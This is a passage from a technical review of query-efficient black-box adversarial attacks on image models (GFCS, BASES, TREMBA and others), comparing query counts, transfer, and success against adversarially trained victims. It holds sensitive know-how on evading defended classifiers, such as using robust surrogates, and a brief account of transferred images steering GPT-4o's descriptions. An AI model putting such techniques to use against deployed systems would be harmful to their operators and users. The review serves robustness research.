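Changing P-RGF's settings had a similar effect. With ODS-RGF's defaults (a step of 0.5 and ten probes per estimate), P-RGF's median on VGG-16 fell from 128 to 48, compared with 44 for ODS-RGF. On ResNet-50, it fell from 62 to 16, below ODS-RGF's 33, though with one extra failure in 2,000. With four surrogates, P-RGF had the lower median on both ResNet-50 (24 against 44) and Inception-v3 (60 against 77), but it failed on eight Inception-v3 images, while ODS-RGF failed on none.

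Tashiro and colleagues had a different explanation for ODS-RGF's advantage over P-RGF in their 2020 comparison. They took it to suggest that more diverse directions gave a more precise gradient estimate. The 2022 results leave little advantage for diversity to explain in untargeted attacks, at least in the median number of queries. However, Tashiro and colleagues found their clearest differences in targeted attacks, where ODS-RGF produced smaller perturbations. Lord and colleagues had no targeted version of either attack, so their results don't bear on that finding.

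Some of the gap between GFCS and the estimators comes from how each attack uses its queries, and tuning the step length can't remove that part. ODS-RGF's medians of 33, 44 and 77 are all multiples of 11, which fits ten probes and one further query per step. If so, the median attack on VGG-16 took four steps, and even an attack that succeeded on its first step would use 11 queries, by which point the median GFCS attack has already finished. To compete with GFCS at such low query counts, an estimator would have to skip the estimate on easy images, as P-RGF does when the surrogate's gradient appears good enough.

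### Whether the added machinery helps

LeBA provides the best evidence in the table that added complexity can help. It is SimBA++ with a surrogate that the attacker retrains on the victim's responses. Retraining lowered the median from 30 to 8 on VGG-16 and from 59 to 27 on Inception-v3, though GFCS got a lower median without it.

These medians leave out the queries used for retraining. Lord and colleagues first ran LeBA in training mode on 1,000 separate images, then measured its performance on the 2,000 test images with the training finished. An attacker with only a few images to perturb would need more queries per image than the table suggests, but with many thousands of images, the training would add few queries to each.

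Tuning was also uneven. Lord and colleagues tuned the step length for GFCS on the same three victim models used in the comparison. They report P-RGF with its defaults and one alternative borrowed from another attack. ODS-RGF, SimBA++ and LeBA appear only with their defaults, although Lord and colleagues say they included any better settings they found. New settings made two of the rivals three to eight times faster, and LeBA would need a much smaller improvement to overtake GFCS.

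They otherwise took care to treat the rival methods fairly. Besides correcting the mismatch in image size, they replaced the non-standard preprocessing in LeBA's public code. ODS-RGF had no public implementation, so they had to write their own, and the ODS-RGF results depend partly on how closely that code matches the original.

These results suggest that P-RGF and ODS-RGF offer no advantage when the attacker wants to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier in as few queries as possible, although they have a slightly higher success rate on Inception-v3. The case against LeBA is weaker, because its retraining visibly helped and its lower query efficiency may be due to the settings used.

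### Targeted attacks, a tighter bound and CIFAR-10

The targeted experiment tests the claim about elaborate methods much less directly, because it compares GFCS only with SimBA-ODS, the attack that GFCS uses as its fallback. Lord and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with four surrogates, choosing each target class at random and running every setting several times. GFCS succeeded on far more images than SimBA-ODS at low query counts.

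The targeted experiment did not include a prior-guided estimator, for practical reasons. P-RGF and LeBA had been published without targeted results or code for targeted attacks. Tashiro and colleagues had reported targeted results for ODS-RGF but released no code for them. TREMBA supports targeted attacks, but its design assumes an l-infinity bound. The experiment therefore shows that loss gradients improve a simple targeted attack, but not how GFCS compares with a prior-guided estimator in the harder targeted setting.

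GFCS also kept its lead at low query counts under the tighter l2 bound of 5.0, even though that bound leaves less room for its long steps.

On CIFAR-10, the victim was a ResNet-110 and the only surrogate was a ResNet-20, a much smaller network of the same family. The perturbation bound was about 1.75. Every attack succeeded on every image well within 10,000 queries, and GFCS was ahead over the first few hundred. This is useful evidence that a surrogate can be much simpler than its victim. Since none of the images were hard to attack, the experiment provides little evidence about performance on hard cases.

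### BASES on ImageNet

Cai and colleagues used 1,000 images and an l-infinity bound of 16 on the 0–255 scale. They allowed BASES at most 50 queries per image and its rivals 500. The main comparison is for targeted attacks, in which GFCS also had a full set of results. For VGG-19, these were:

| Attack | Surrogates | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 20 | 50 | 95.9% | 3.0 |
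| GFCS | 20 | 500 | 89.1% | 101 |
| TREMBA | 4, used to train a generator | 500 | 89.2% | 92 |

BASES succeeded more often than TREMBA and GFCS, using about 31 times fewer queries than TREMBA and 34 times fewer than GFCS, so it easily passes Huang and Zhang's test. It did even better on the other two victim models, succeeding 99.4% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 99.7% on ResNeXt-50, with an average of 1.8 queries on each.

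The averages cover only successful attacks. Cai and colleagues don't say so directly, but the figures for another attack in their supplement are consistent only if failures are excluded. Counting each failure at the attack's own query limit gives means of about 4.9 for BASES, 144 for GFCS and 136 for TREMBA, which hardly changes the ratio between BASES and the others. If each BASES failure is counted as 500 queries, as for GFCS and TREMBA, its mean rises to about 23 and its advantage shrinks to a factor of six. This count is harsh on BASES, because its attacker would have stopped after 50 queries.

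The different limits favour the rivals on success rate, since they had ten times as many queries. But Lord and colleagues designed GFCS for a much larger budget, and its success rate of 89.1% after 500 queries might have been higher after 10,000.

The methods differ less on untargeted attacks than on targeted ones. Cai and colleagues report that all five attacks they compared reached nearly perfect success within 500 queries. BASES exceeded 99% with one or two queries on average, while the others needed tens or hundreds to approach 100%.

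Easy target classes don't seem to explain the targeted results. Most of the experiments used target classes from a NeurIPS 2017 dataset, to which the DenseNet-121 victim gave an average probability of about 0.000009. In a separate test on 100 images, Cai and colleagues compared these with the victim's second choice and its least likely class:

| Target class | Average starting probability | Success rate | Mean queries |
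|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 |
| From the NeurIPS 2017 dataset | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Least likely | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 |

Even the hardest targets took little more than two queries. This norm bound gives the attack so much freedom that the victim model's initial score for the target class hardly affects the number of queries.

### Whether the comparison was fair to GFCS

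Lord and colleagues designed and tested GFCS for the l2 norm, so Cai and colleagues had to adapt it. They tried six step lengths between 0.0005 and 0.2 and kept the best, 0.005. This was an important precaution because SimBA-ODS was very sensitive to its step length.

Another comparison used an l2 bound of 3,128 on the 0–255 scale, equivalent to the 12.3 in the GFCS paper. GFCS did about as well as it had under the l-infinity bound, and BASES was still well ahead on all three victims, so the change of norm is unlikely to explain its lead.

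The comparison may be less fair than it seems, because the two attacks use the same 20 surrogates very differently. BASES uses all 20 for every image it sends, while GFCS uses one per query, which Cai and colleagues think is why GFCS is slower. With 20 surrogates, each stall in GFCS also takes 40 queries before the attacker turns to the fallback, so a dozen stalls would nearly use up the limit of 500. Lord and colleagues never tested GFCS with more than four surrogates, and a smaller pool might have suited it better here.

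Cai and colleagues chose the settings for BASES using the first 100 test images, so tuning and testing overlapped, but they say the same trends appeared on all 1,000. They set the step size for the weights to 0.005, a tenth of each surrogate's starting weight, and results barely changed when they tried values from 0.001 to 0.02 or shuffled the order of the surrogates. The inner loop's step size mattered more. The overlap may have slightly improved the reported results for BASES, but it can't account for a thirtyfold difference.

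### Four surrogates or twenty

The comparison with TREMBA is less even because BASES had more surrogates. Cai and colleagues used the TREMBA generators that Huang and Zhang had already trained, each on VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. BASES had these four and 16 more. When Cai and colleagues restricted BASES to the same four, it led only at low query counts, and TREMBA reached a higher success rate with more queries.

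On VGG-19, with the same surrogates, BASES needed fewer queries but TREMBA succeeded more often, a trade-off similar to the one between GFCS and LeBA on Inception-v3. TREMBA's generator can apparently produce successful perturbations that BASES cannot find with any weighting of the four surrogates. Cai and colleagues attribute TREMBA's high success rate to the wide range of perturbations it can generate.

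There is also a case for the unequal comparison. A BASES attacker can add a pretrained surrogate without training anything, while a TREMBA attacker has to train a new generator for every target class. Cai and colleagues chose not to train generators with 20 surrogates because it would have taken a lot of computation and been hard to tune. If attackers are compared on what they can achieve with a given amount of preparation, the ease of adding surrogates is a real advantage of the simpler method. But that advantage comes from having more models, so the table can't show that searching over weights is better than searching with a generator.

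The target classes also differed. TREMBA had generators for only six classes, so each of its attacks targeted one of those, while BASES and GFCS used the NeurIPS classes. The choice of target made only a small difference for BASES, but it is unclear whether the same is true of TREMBA.

Tashiro and colleagues had already found that ODS-RGF, when started from the output of a strong transfer attack, performed about as well as TREMBA. This combination does not require training a generator and is not restricted to the l-infinity norm. A good starting image from existing models therefore appears to provide much of the benefit that TREMBA gets from training.

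### The Simulator Attack on TinyImageNet

Cai and colleagues compared BASES with the Simulator Attack on 1,000 TinyImageNet images, using the three victims and 16 other networks chosen for the Simulator Attack. Targeted attacks had an l2 bound of 4.6 and untargeted ones an l-infinity bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each cell below shows the success rate and the mean and median number of queries. Bandits is the attack that the Simulator Attack builds on.

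| Victim model and goal | Bandits | Simulator Attack | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 85.1% / 2,724 / 1,860 | 89.8% / 1,959 / 1,399 | 100% / 1.5 / 1 |
| DenseNet-121, untargeted | 99.2% / 964 / 520 | 99.4% / 811 / 431 | 100% / 1.0 / 1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d), targeted | 72.2% / 3,550 / 2,700 | 84.9% / 2,558 / 1,966 | 100% / 2.0 / 1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d), untargeted | 94.1% / 1,737 / 954 | 96.8% / 1,380 / 850 | 100% / 1.0 / 1 |

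The results on the third victim, a larger ResNeXt-101, were nearly the same. In the targeted attack on the smaller ResNeXt-101, the Simulator Attack needed 1,279 times as many queries as BASES, whose slowest attack took 26 queries.

Ma, Chen and Yong's simulator reduced the mean number of queries by 13% to 30% compared with Bandits across the three victim models, and raised the success rate on each. This saving is far smaller than the gap between either attack and BASES.

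That gap mostly reflects the different information the two attacks use. The Simulator Attack learns to predict a victim's scores from recordings of past attacks. Its search doesn't follow the gradients of models trained on TinyImageNet, whereas BASES follows them from the first query. So the table is strong evidence that an attacker who holds 16 trained models should use their gradients directly, but it has little value as a test of whether BASES improves on other attacks that already do so.

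### Medians, means and the cost outside the query count

The headline query counts for GFCS and BASES can't be compared. The GFCS result is a median of 6 queries over all images, for untargeted attacks under an l2 bound with one surrogate, while the BASES result is a mean of 3.0 queries over successful images, for targeted attacks under an l-infinity bound with 20 surrogates. In the one experiment that included both, GFCS used a mean of 101 queries. Part of the increase from 6 to 101 comes from the harder goal, and part probably comes from long attacks, which raise a mean but barely affect a median.

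Neither paper's query count includes computation on the surrogates, and leaving it out favours BASES more. With ten inner steps and 20 surrogates, a successful BASES attack on VGG-19 averaged three queries but needed about 600 surrogate gradients. GFCS averaged 101 queries with at most one surrogate gradient per query, or about a sixth as many gradients.

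## How much of the success is transfer and how much is search

A BASES attack makes its first image with equal ensemble weights and no information from the victim model. The success rate at the first query therefore measures transfer, and any further gain comes from the later queries.

The table separates the contributions of transfer and search for targeted attacks with 20 surrogates. The first two numeric columns are success rates reported by Cai and colleagues. The last two are derived from those rates and the mean query counts.

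| Victim model | First query | Within 50 queries | Share of first-query failures solved later | Mean queries on those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 54% | 95.9% | 91% | about 5.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5% | 99.4% | 98% | about 4.3 |

Transfer alone accounts for 56% of the successes on VGG-19 and 76% on DenseNet-121. In untargeted attacks, the first query succeeded on more than 94% of images, so the search could add at most six percentage points.

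This also explains why the median query count is so often 1. If the first image fools the victim more than half the time, the median is 1 however well the search works. The medians of 1 on TinyImageNet are therefore evidence only of strong transfer.

BASES's low query count isn't only a result of its strong first image. On VGG-19, it needed about 5.6 queries on the images where transfer had failed, while GFCS averaged 101 over all its successes, including the easy images.

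### Random search from the same starting image

Cai and colleagues tested whether a different search would do as well from the same good start. They passed the images that failed at the first query to Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that improve the victim's loss. The overall success rate was 64.7% on VGG-19, 83.8% on DenseNet-121 and 84.3% on ResNeXt-50, compared with 95.9%, 99.4% and 99.7% for BASES.

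On VGG-19, random search solved about 23% of the images that transfer had missed, compared with 91% for BASES. On DenseNet-121, random search solved about 34%, compared with 98% for BASES. Both searches started from the same images and used the victim's scores, so the difference must come from the candidates they tried.

Square Attack can produce almost any perturbation within the norm bound, but very few of these move the victim towards one particular class out of 1,000. A new patch can also overwrite a useful part of the transferred perturbation. BASES can produce far fewer perturbations, but its inner loop optimises each one to fool the surrogates, so they are much more likely to work.

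The comparison changes two things at once, though. Square Attack searches a larger space and stops using the surrogates' gradients after the first query, whereas BASES computes many more of those gradients before each new query. The control therefore shows that continuing to use the surrogates helps, but it can't show that the benefit comes from adjusting their weights.

### Very small changes to the weights

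The weights change little during these attacks. The first update moves a weight from 0.05 to either 0.0547 or 0.0452. A 50-query attack makes little more than one full pass over the weights, so most of them change once, by roughly a tenth of their value.

Most attacks end long before that. An image that succeeds on the sixth query has had at most three of its 20 weights changed.

Such small weight changes have little effect on the perturbation. Under the assumptions of the earlier three-surrogate estimate, raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.0547 would reverse the sign of the first inner step at about 0.7% of positions. Even after a full pass, the first step would differ from the equal-weight step at only about 3% of positions. Later steps can amplify these differences, but they alone are unlikely to have raised the success rate from 54% to 96%.

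Some of the gain that looks like a better choice of weights could come from running the white-box attack for longer. The published pseudocode suggests that each inner run starts from the last perturbation the attacker kept, not from the clean image. If so, every update also optimises the perturbation further. With 10 steps per run, the image sent at the first query has had 10 steps, while the one sent at the sixth has had 40 because it follows four successive runs.

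This is an inference from the pseudocode and the published numbers, not a finding that Cai and colleagues reported. The instructions published with their code give the command for attacking DenseNet-121 with 20 surrogates, but they don't specify where each inner run starts. If every run starts from the clean image, there is no extra optimisation, but the attacker still gets many slightly different attempts. That could be enough to succeed on images where the first attempt only narrowly failed.

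Changing the size of the weight step or the order of the surrogates made little difference to BASES, even though Cai and colleagues tried steps from 2% to 40% of a starting weight. Both results fit either of these explanations better than they fit careful tuning of the weights. If success depended on raising the weight of the right surrogate, that surrogate's place in the order should matter, because most attacks end after the first few surrogates.

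The search guided by the victim's exact gradient did about as well as the query-based search. This could mean that coordinate descent finds good weights efficiently, or that the precise weights hardly matter.

### An attack without score feedback

The label-only attack replays images saved from a stand-in model. It is the closest to a control because the real victim's scores never influence the weights. Cai and colleagues report that its success rate on ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, rose from 18% to 63% as the attacker tried more of the saved images.

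Feedback from ViT-L-16 can't explain this rise, because the attacker used its outputs only to decide when to stop. The remaining explanations are that the later images had more optimisation, that the attacker had more attempts, or that weights that suited the stand-in also suited ViT-L-16. The third would be a real benefit of tuning the weights, but this experiment can't separate it from the other two. It does show that a sequence of BASES images can more than triple the success rate without any scores from the victim.

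### Signs of extra optimisation in the surrogates

In their 2023 experiments on detectors and segmentation models, Cai and colleagues also report how often the attacks fooled the surrogates themselves, which gives another clue. If the search only shifted weight from one surrogate to another, success should tend to rise on one and fall on the other. Balancing the losses had this effect in most settings. On COCO photographs at the tightest norm bound, it raised success on Faster R-CNN from 19.6% to 57.2% and lowered success on YOLOv3 from 79.7% to 65.3%.

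By contrast, the weight search raised success on Faster R-CNN from 19.6% to 49.8% and on YOLOv3 from 79.7% to 97.8% in the same setting, starting from unbalanced weights. Success on both surrogates rose in all 14 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three norm bounds, balanced and unbalanced starts, and runs with Deformable DETR in place of YOLOv3. Longer optimisation would produce this pattern, and so would counting a surrogate as fooled if any of the five images fooled it. The tables don't rule out that way of counting.

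The segmentation results also suggest that one inner run leaves room for improvement. With a single surrogate and no queries, the targeted attack changed that surrogate's predictions as intended for only 69.5% of the pixels in the chosen region, even though the attacker had its exact gradients. With a second surrogate and 20 queries, the figure for the first surrogate rose to 84.6%, even though the perturbation had to fool an additional model.

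A fixed-weight run would resolve most of this uncertainty. The attacker would keep the weights equal, continue the inner loop for as many steps as BASES takes, and query the victim at the same points. Comparing this run with BASES would show how much changing the weights helps. None of the published comparisons discussed here includes such a run. Until one does, the gain from 54% to 96% is best treated as the combined effect of new weights, more attempts and possibly more optimisation.

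### What more surrogates add

Cai and colleagues ran BASES with 4, 10 and 20 surrogates and found that larger ensembles succeeded more often. More surrogates improve the first image and give the search more weights to adjust.

The 2023 segmentation experiments make it possible to separate the effects of transfer and search. The table averages the targeted results over four victim models (PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 backbone). Each percentage is the share of pixels in the chosen region that changed to the target class.

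| Surrogates | No feedback | After 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | – |
| 2 | 30.8% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 80.2% |

Two surrogates with 20 queries did much better than five surrogates with no queries. Transfer improved only slightly and unevenly as the ensemble grew, and adding the third surrogate made it worse, but after 20 queries every additional surrogate helped. In this setting the later queries contributed far more than the extra models, although the doubt about extra optimisation applies here too.

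For image classifiers, there is now a much larger study of ensemble size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested targeted transfer with between 1 and 64 surrogates, chosen at random for each ensemble. They used 100 images, five target classes and a norm bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale, half the bound in the main BASES experiments. The attacker got no feedback from the victim. They found that success followed

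success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates. The slope α depends on the victim's architecture, and C also depends on the attack's settings and the target class. Under this formula, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 4 surrogates to 8 helps as much as going from 32 to 64. BASES's increase from 4 to 20 is about 2.3 doublings. Another increase of that size would take 100 surrogates.

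The formula describes averages and can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues had to reduce the norm bound to 2 in their untargeted tests because success would otherwise have reached its ceiling too quickly. They also found that results from small ensembles varied widely with the choice of models. A comparison of one set of four surrogates with one set of 20 may therefore partly reflect which four the researchers picked.

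Adding up more losses can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled one another as the ensemble grew. With MI-FGSM, the transfer method that Cai and colleagues call MIM, the average gradient shrank towards zero and the optimisation eventually stalled. Success still rose with ensemble size, but more slowly than with methods designed to reduce the conflict. BASES also uses a plain weighted sum, so its 20-surrogate ensemble may transfer less well than the same models could with a better inner loop. A better inner loop would raise the first-query success rate and leave less for the search to do.

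Transfer alone can often succeed when the surrogates are suitable. Liu and colleagues attacked commercial models that describe images, using 12 image encoders from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. They did not adjust the images based on GPT-4o's answers, yet at a norm bound of 16 those answers included the attacker's target in 99% of cases when the target was a cat and 52% when it was a car.

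Larger ensembles also take more memory and time. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an ordinary ensemble of four surrogates had an average success rate of 45.2% over eight victims and needed 18.4 GB of memory, compared with 40.6% and 13.3 GB for an ensemble of three. A selective version that drew on four surrogates but used only three at each step also reached 45.2%, with the same memory use as the smaller ensemble. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of a larger pool without running every model at every step.

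### Close relatives in the pool

The high success rate on the first query may also be due to how closely some surrogates resembled the victims. The BASES pool for ImageNet included VGG-13 and VGG-16, which differ from the VGG-19 victim mainly in their number of layers, and DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201, which are close relatives of the DenseNet-121 victim. A real attacker may not have surrogates this similar to the victim.

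In segmentation, attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the victim. Cai and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on Cityscapes using a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone as the only surrogate. The attack reduced the accuracy score of a DeepLabV3 victim with the same backbone to 5.1%, but that of a PSPNet victim with a ResNet-101 backbone only to 24.2%. Sharing a backbone mattered much more than sharing the rest of the design.

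The next table extends the earlier comparison of ensemble backbones to smaller ensembles. The victim, a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, scored 78.5% on clean images from Pascal VOC. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | ResNet-50 backbones, no feedback | ResNet-50 backbones, 20 queries | ResNet-101 backbones, no feedback | ResNet-101 backbones, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
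| 1 | 38.5% | – | 24.8% | – |
| 3 | 32.0% | 24.8% | 17.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 24.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

Without feedback, one surrogate with the victim's backbone was about as good as six with the other backbone. Three matching surrogates without feedback did slightly better than six mismatched ones with 20 queries. With six surrogates, the later queries removed 68% of the victim's remaining accuracy when the backbones matched, compared with 26% when they didn't. So, at least for these models, the search works best when transfer is already good.

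The classifier results show that BASES can succeed without a surrogate of the victim's architecture. On TinyImageNet, it succeeded on every image against two ResNeXt-101 victims, although none of its 16 surrogates was a ResNeXt. But a ResNeXt is a modified ResNet, so any ResNets in the pool would be fairly similar to the victims.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with victims that differed in architecture from their 64 surrogates, which included ResNets and Wide ResNets. Their best attack had a targeted success rate of 77% to 79% on ResNeXt-50 and 58% to 65% on ConvNeXt and Swin-v2, a transformer. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, the ordinary four-model ensemble fooled VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 about 78% of the time, but two transformers only 30% to 34% of the time. The label-only attack's 18% starting rate on ViT-L-16 is consistent with this gap, though that attack used a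 different procedure.

Surrogates from the VGG family also can't explain all of BASES's success on VGG-19. The four-surrogate ensemble from the TREMBA comparison included VGG-16 but did worse than the full pool. One of the 16 models added in the full pool was VGG-13, so the improvement may come from a second VGG surrogate as well as from greater variety. Repeating the attack without either VGG network in the pool would show how much they contribute.

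Researchers have started to build this distinction into their tests. TransferBench, a benchmark from Brau, Pintor and colleagues, has separate scenarios for homogeneous and heterogeneous pairings of surrogates and victim. It also treats attacking the surrogates and using queries to refine the ensemble's weights as separate problems.

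## Later tests and robust victim models

Most of the victim models so far were ordinary classifiers with no defence against attack. Lord and colleagues also ran GFCS against an Inception-v3 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers attack a network as it learns and teach it to label the perturbed images correctly. The attacker had the same four ordinary surrogates as before, and the test used 800 ImageNet images that the victim classified correctly. GFCS was again the most efficient attack.

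The defence was weak, however, because the developers had trained the network only against single-step attacks, which compute one gradient and move the whole permitted distance along it. A network can learn to defeat that step without removing the adversarial examples around the image. In the earlier approximation, a step of size η changes the loss by ηa + ½η²c, where a is the slope and c the curvature. If a is 1 and c is −2, a full step of size 1 leaves the loss unchanged. A step of half that size raises it by 0.25, and the attacker can then compute a new gradient and continue. Lord and colleagues note that the network's developers had acknowledged its vulnerability to iterative white-box attacks. GFCS is also iterative, so its success here is little evidence of how it would perform against stronger defences.

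Lord and colleagues end their paper by asking where the assumption of good transfer might fail. They say such a case would involve networks that have learned to respond differently from one another. Networks trained against multi-step attacks are obvious candidates.

### BASES against stronger defences

In *RobustBlack* (2024, revised February 2026), Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy ran 13 black-box attacks, including BASES and TREMBA but not GFCS, against defended ImageNet models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under strong attack. All the attacks were untargeted, on 5,000 images, with an l-infinity bound of 4 on the 0–255 scale, a quarter of the bound in the main BASES experiments.

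BASES had ten ordinary surrogates, including the four that TREMBA used to train its generator. Djilani and colleagues kept most settings at their published defaults: ten inner steps, weighted losses and a weight step of 0.005. With ten surrogates, that step is 5% of each starting weight. This is half the proportion that Cai and colleagues used, but Cai and colleagues' results had barely changed over a much wider range of step sizes.

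BASES made 20 weight updates per image, while TREMBA could use about 4,000 queries and Square Attack, which has no surrogate, could use 1,000. The success rates therefore compare the attacks at roughly their usual query budgets rather than at equal ones.

(An appendix to the study wrongly describes BASES as a boundary attack. The main text and the table of settings describe the right algorithm, so this looks like a mistake in the write-up only.)

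### The smaller bound and the robust training

Djilani and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training by attacking two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They also varied the norm bound. The table shows the success rates, all obtained with ordinary surrogates.

| Norm bound (0–255 scale) | BASES, ordinary victim | BASES, robust victim | TREMBA, ordinary victim | TREMBA, robust victim |
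|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.08% | 2.83% | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| 8 | 96.06% | 5.09% | 99.45% | 9.52% |
| 16 | 99.56% | 13.76% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

The smaller bound explains only a small part of the drop. On the ordinary victim, reducing the bound from 16 to 4 lowered the success rate of BASES by about 18 percentage points. Replacing the ordinary victim with the robust one at a bound of 4 lowered it by 78 points. Even with a bound four times as large, BASES did far worse on the robust network than on the ordinary one.

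The bottom row also gives some outside support to the original BASES results. Cai and colleagues reported untargeted success rates above 99% at a bound of 16, and Djilani and colleagues got a similar rate on a different victim model with half as many surrogates.

At the tightest bound, two more elaborate methods, TREMBA and LGV, beat BASES on the ordinary victim. LGV is a pure transfer attack, meaning it uses no feedback from the victim, and it succeeded on 90.11% of images. It continues to train a surrogate at a high learning rate, saves 40 versions along the way and attacks them together. Its surrogate was a WideResNet-50, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 victim, an advantage that may not carry over to other victims. At a bound of 16, all three methods succeeded on more than 99% of images.

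On the robust victim, TREMBA's lead over BASES grew with the perturbation bound, from less than one percentage point at 4 to about 19 at 16. Across all nine robust victims, TREMBA succeeded about two to four times as often as BASES at a bound of 16. TREMBA's trained generator clearly did better here, but it had a far larger query budget.

BASES could not make up the difference by using more queries. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budgets at a bound of 16, its success rate on each robust victim rose by at most 0.3 percentage points, while TREMBA's rose by about 4 to 6. At a bound of 4, they also increased the number of inner steps in BASES from 10 to 40, and its success rate on the robust ResNet-50 fell slightly, from 2.83% to 2.56%. Longer optimisation may help BASES against ordinary victims, but here it only fitted the perturbation more closely to surrogates that were a poor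 match for the robust victim.

### What the attacks failed to find

Adversarial training can lower an attack's success rate by reducing the number of images that have an adversarial example within the norm bound, or by leaving adversarial examples where the attack doesn't search. Comparing black-box success with white-box success helps to distinguish these two effects.

AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, uses the victim's own gradients. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that it succeeded on all 1,000 test images against an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same bound of 4. Djilani and colleagues found that it succeeded on 43.84% of images against the robust ResNet-50, so adversarial training protected more than half the images even from an attacker with full access.

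But this explains only part of BASES's failure. On the ordinary victim, it succeeded about 81% as often as AutoAttack. At the same ratio, it would have succeeded on about 36% of images on the robust victim, but it succeeded on only 2.83%, about 6% of AutoAttack's rate. The calculation is rough because some of the remaining adversarial examples are probably harder to find, but a twelvefold shortfall suggests that the attack was mostly searching in the wrong places.

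Square Attack's results support this reading. It used no surrogate models, yet it succeeded on 16.05% of images on the robust ResNet-50, nearly six times the rate of BASES. Against these victims, random search with 1,000 queries worked better than ten ordinary surrogates with a few dozen queries.

### Why a larger pool may not help

BASES can only combine directions that its surrogates provide. Suppose that each surrogate's normalised gradient has a cosine of c_i with the victim's gradient, and that the surrogates' gradients are perpendicular to one another. The best possible weights are then proportional to c_i, and the combined direction has a cosine of

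√(c_1² + c_2² + … + c_N²)

If all the cosines are equal, a pool of N surrogates improves on a single one by a factor of √N. Ten surrogates with cosines of 0.05 could give a combined cosine of about 0.16, which is very useful in so many dimensions. If their cosines were 0.002, about the average absolute value for a random direction, the combined cosine could be only about 0.006.

Real pools usually gain less than this because the gradients of ordinary networks partly align with each other. If every pair of surrogate gradients has a cosine of 0.3, for example, the factor for ten surrogates falls from 3.2 to 1.6. This calculation covers only a single step, while BASES takes several and uses the sign of the combined gradient. It still shows why adjusting the weights can't compensate for a pool in which every surrogate's gradient is poorly aligned with the victim's.

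Djilani and colleagues measured gradient similarity directly on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust victims matched those of robust surrogates better than those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. They attribute this to weaknesses that ordinary networks share and adversarial training corrects. An attack built on ordinary surrogates targets those weaknesses, which the robust victim no longer has.

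One defended victim, which combined the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, was an exception. AutoAttack succeeded on slightly fewer images than on any other victim, but BASES succeeded on 4.77%, its highest rate on any of the nine. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the victim was vulnerable because its ordinary network resembled the surrogates.

GFCS might cope somewhat better with poor surrogates, because it can step in either direction and add up many small gains. If its default steps of 2.0 were all perpendicular, about 38 would fit within the usual l2 bound, and the cosine between their sum and the victim's gradient would be about six times that of each step. That cosine would still be only about 0.012 if each surrogate were no better than random.

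### Robust surrogates

RobustBench collects robust models for public use, so an attacker can download them as easily as ordinary ones. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101 as a surrogate. For methods that use several surrogates, they added an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer. The table shows success rates at a bound of 4.

| Victim model | AutoAttack | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | TREMBA, ordinary surrogates | TREMBA, robust surrogates |
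|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | – | 81.08% | 17.94% | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 50.53% | 2.36% | 11.95% | 4.06% | 10.58% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 25.95% | 1.16% | 12.02% | 1.47% | 4.94% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 25.48% | 4.77% | 11.77% | 2.94% | 5.33% |
| Swin-L, robust | 25.98% | 1.26% | 12.55% | 1.25% | 4.40% |

Against Swin-L, the top model on the leaderboard at the time, replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones raised the success rate of BASES from 1.26% to 12.55%. This took it from about 5% of AutoAttack's rate to nearly half. The main cause of the low rate was therefore the ordinary surrogates rather than the search.

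With robust surrogates, BASES did better than TREMBA on all four robust victims in the table. On the three strongest victims, it had a higher success rate than any other attack tested with robust surrogates. It also beat Square Attack on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, where Square Attack's success rates were 8.65% and 8.56%. On the robust ResNet-18, seven of the nine pure transfer attacks did better than BASES, and Square Attack had a success rate of 20.58%.

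Much of this success may have come from transfer alone. MI-FGSM, a pure transfer attack using only the robust WideResNet-101, succeeded on 8.94% of images against Swin-L. BASES added a second surrogate, score feedback and several attempts, which together raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. The second surrogate, Swin-B, was a smaller version of Swin-L from the same research group, trained with a similar method. But the result on ConvNeXt-L was almost as good, so their similar architecture can't explain all of the improvement.

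An elaborate method can also make a robust surrogate less robust. LGV trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate, which removed the WideResNet-101's robustness completely. AutoAttack fooled every version that Djilani and colleagues checked. With these surrogates, LGV succeeded on only 1.57% of images against Swin-L. BASES leaves its surrogates unchanged, so the attacker keeps the full benefit of choosing a robust one.

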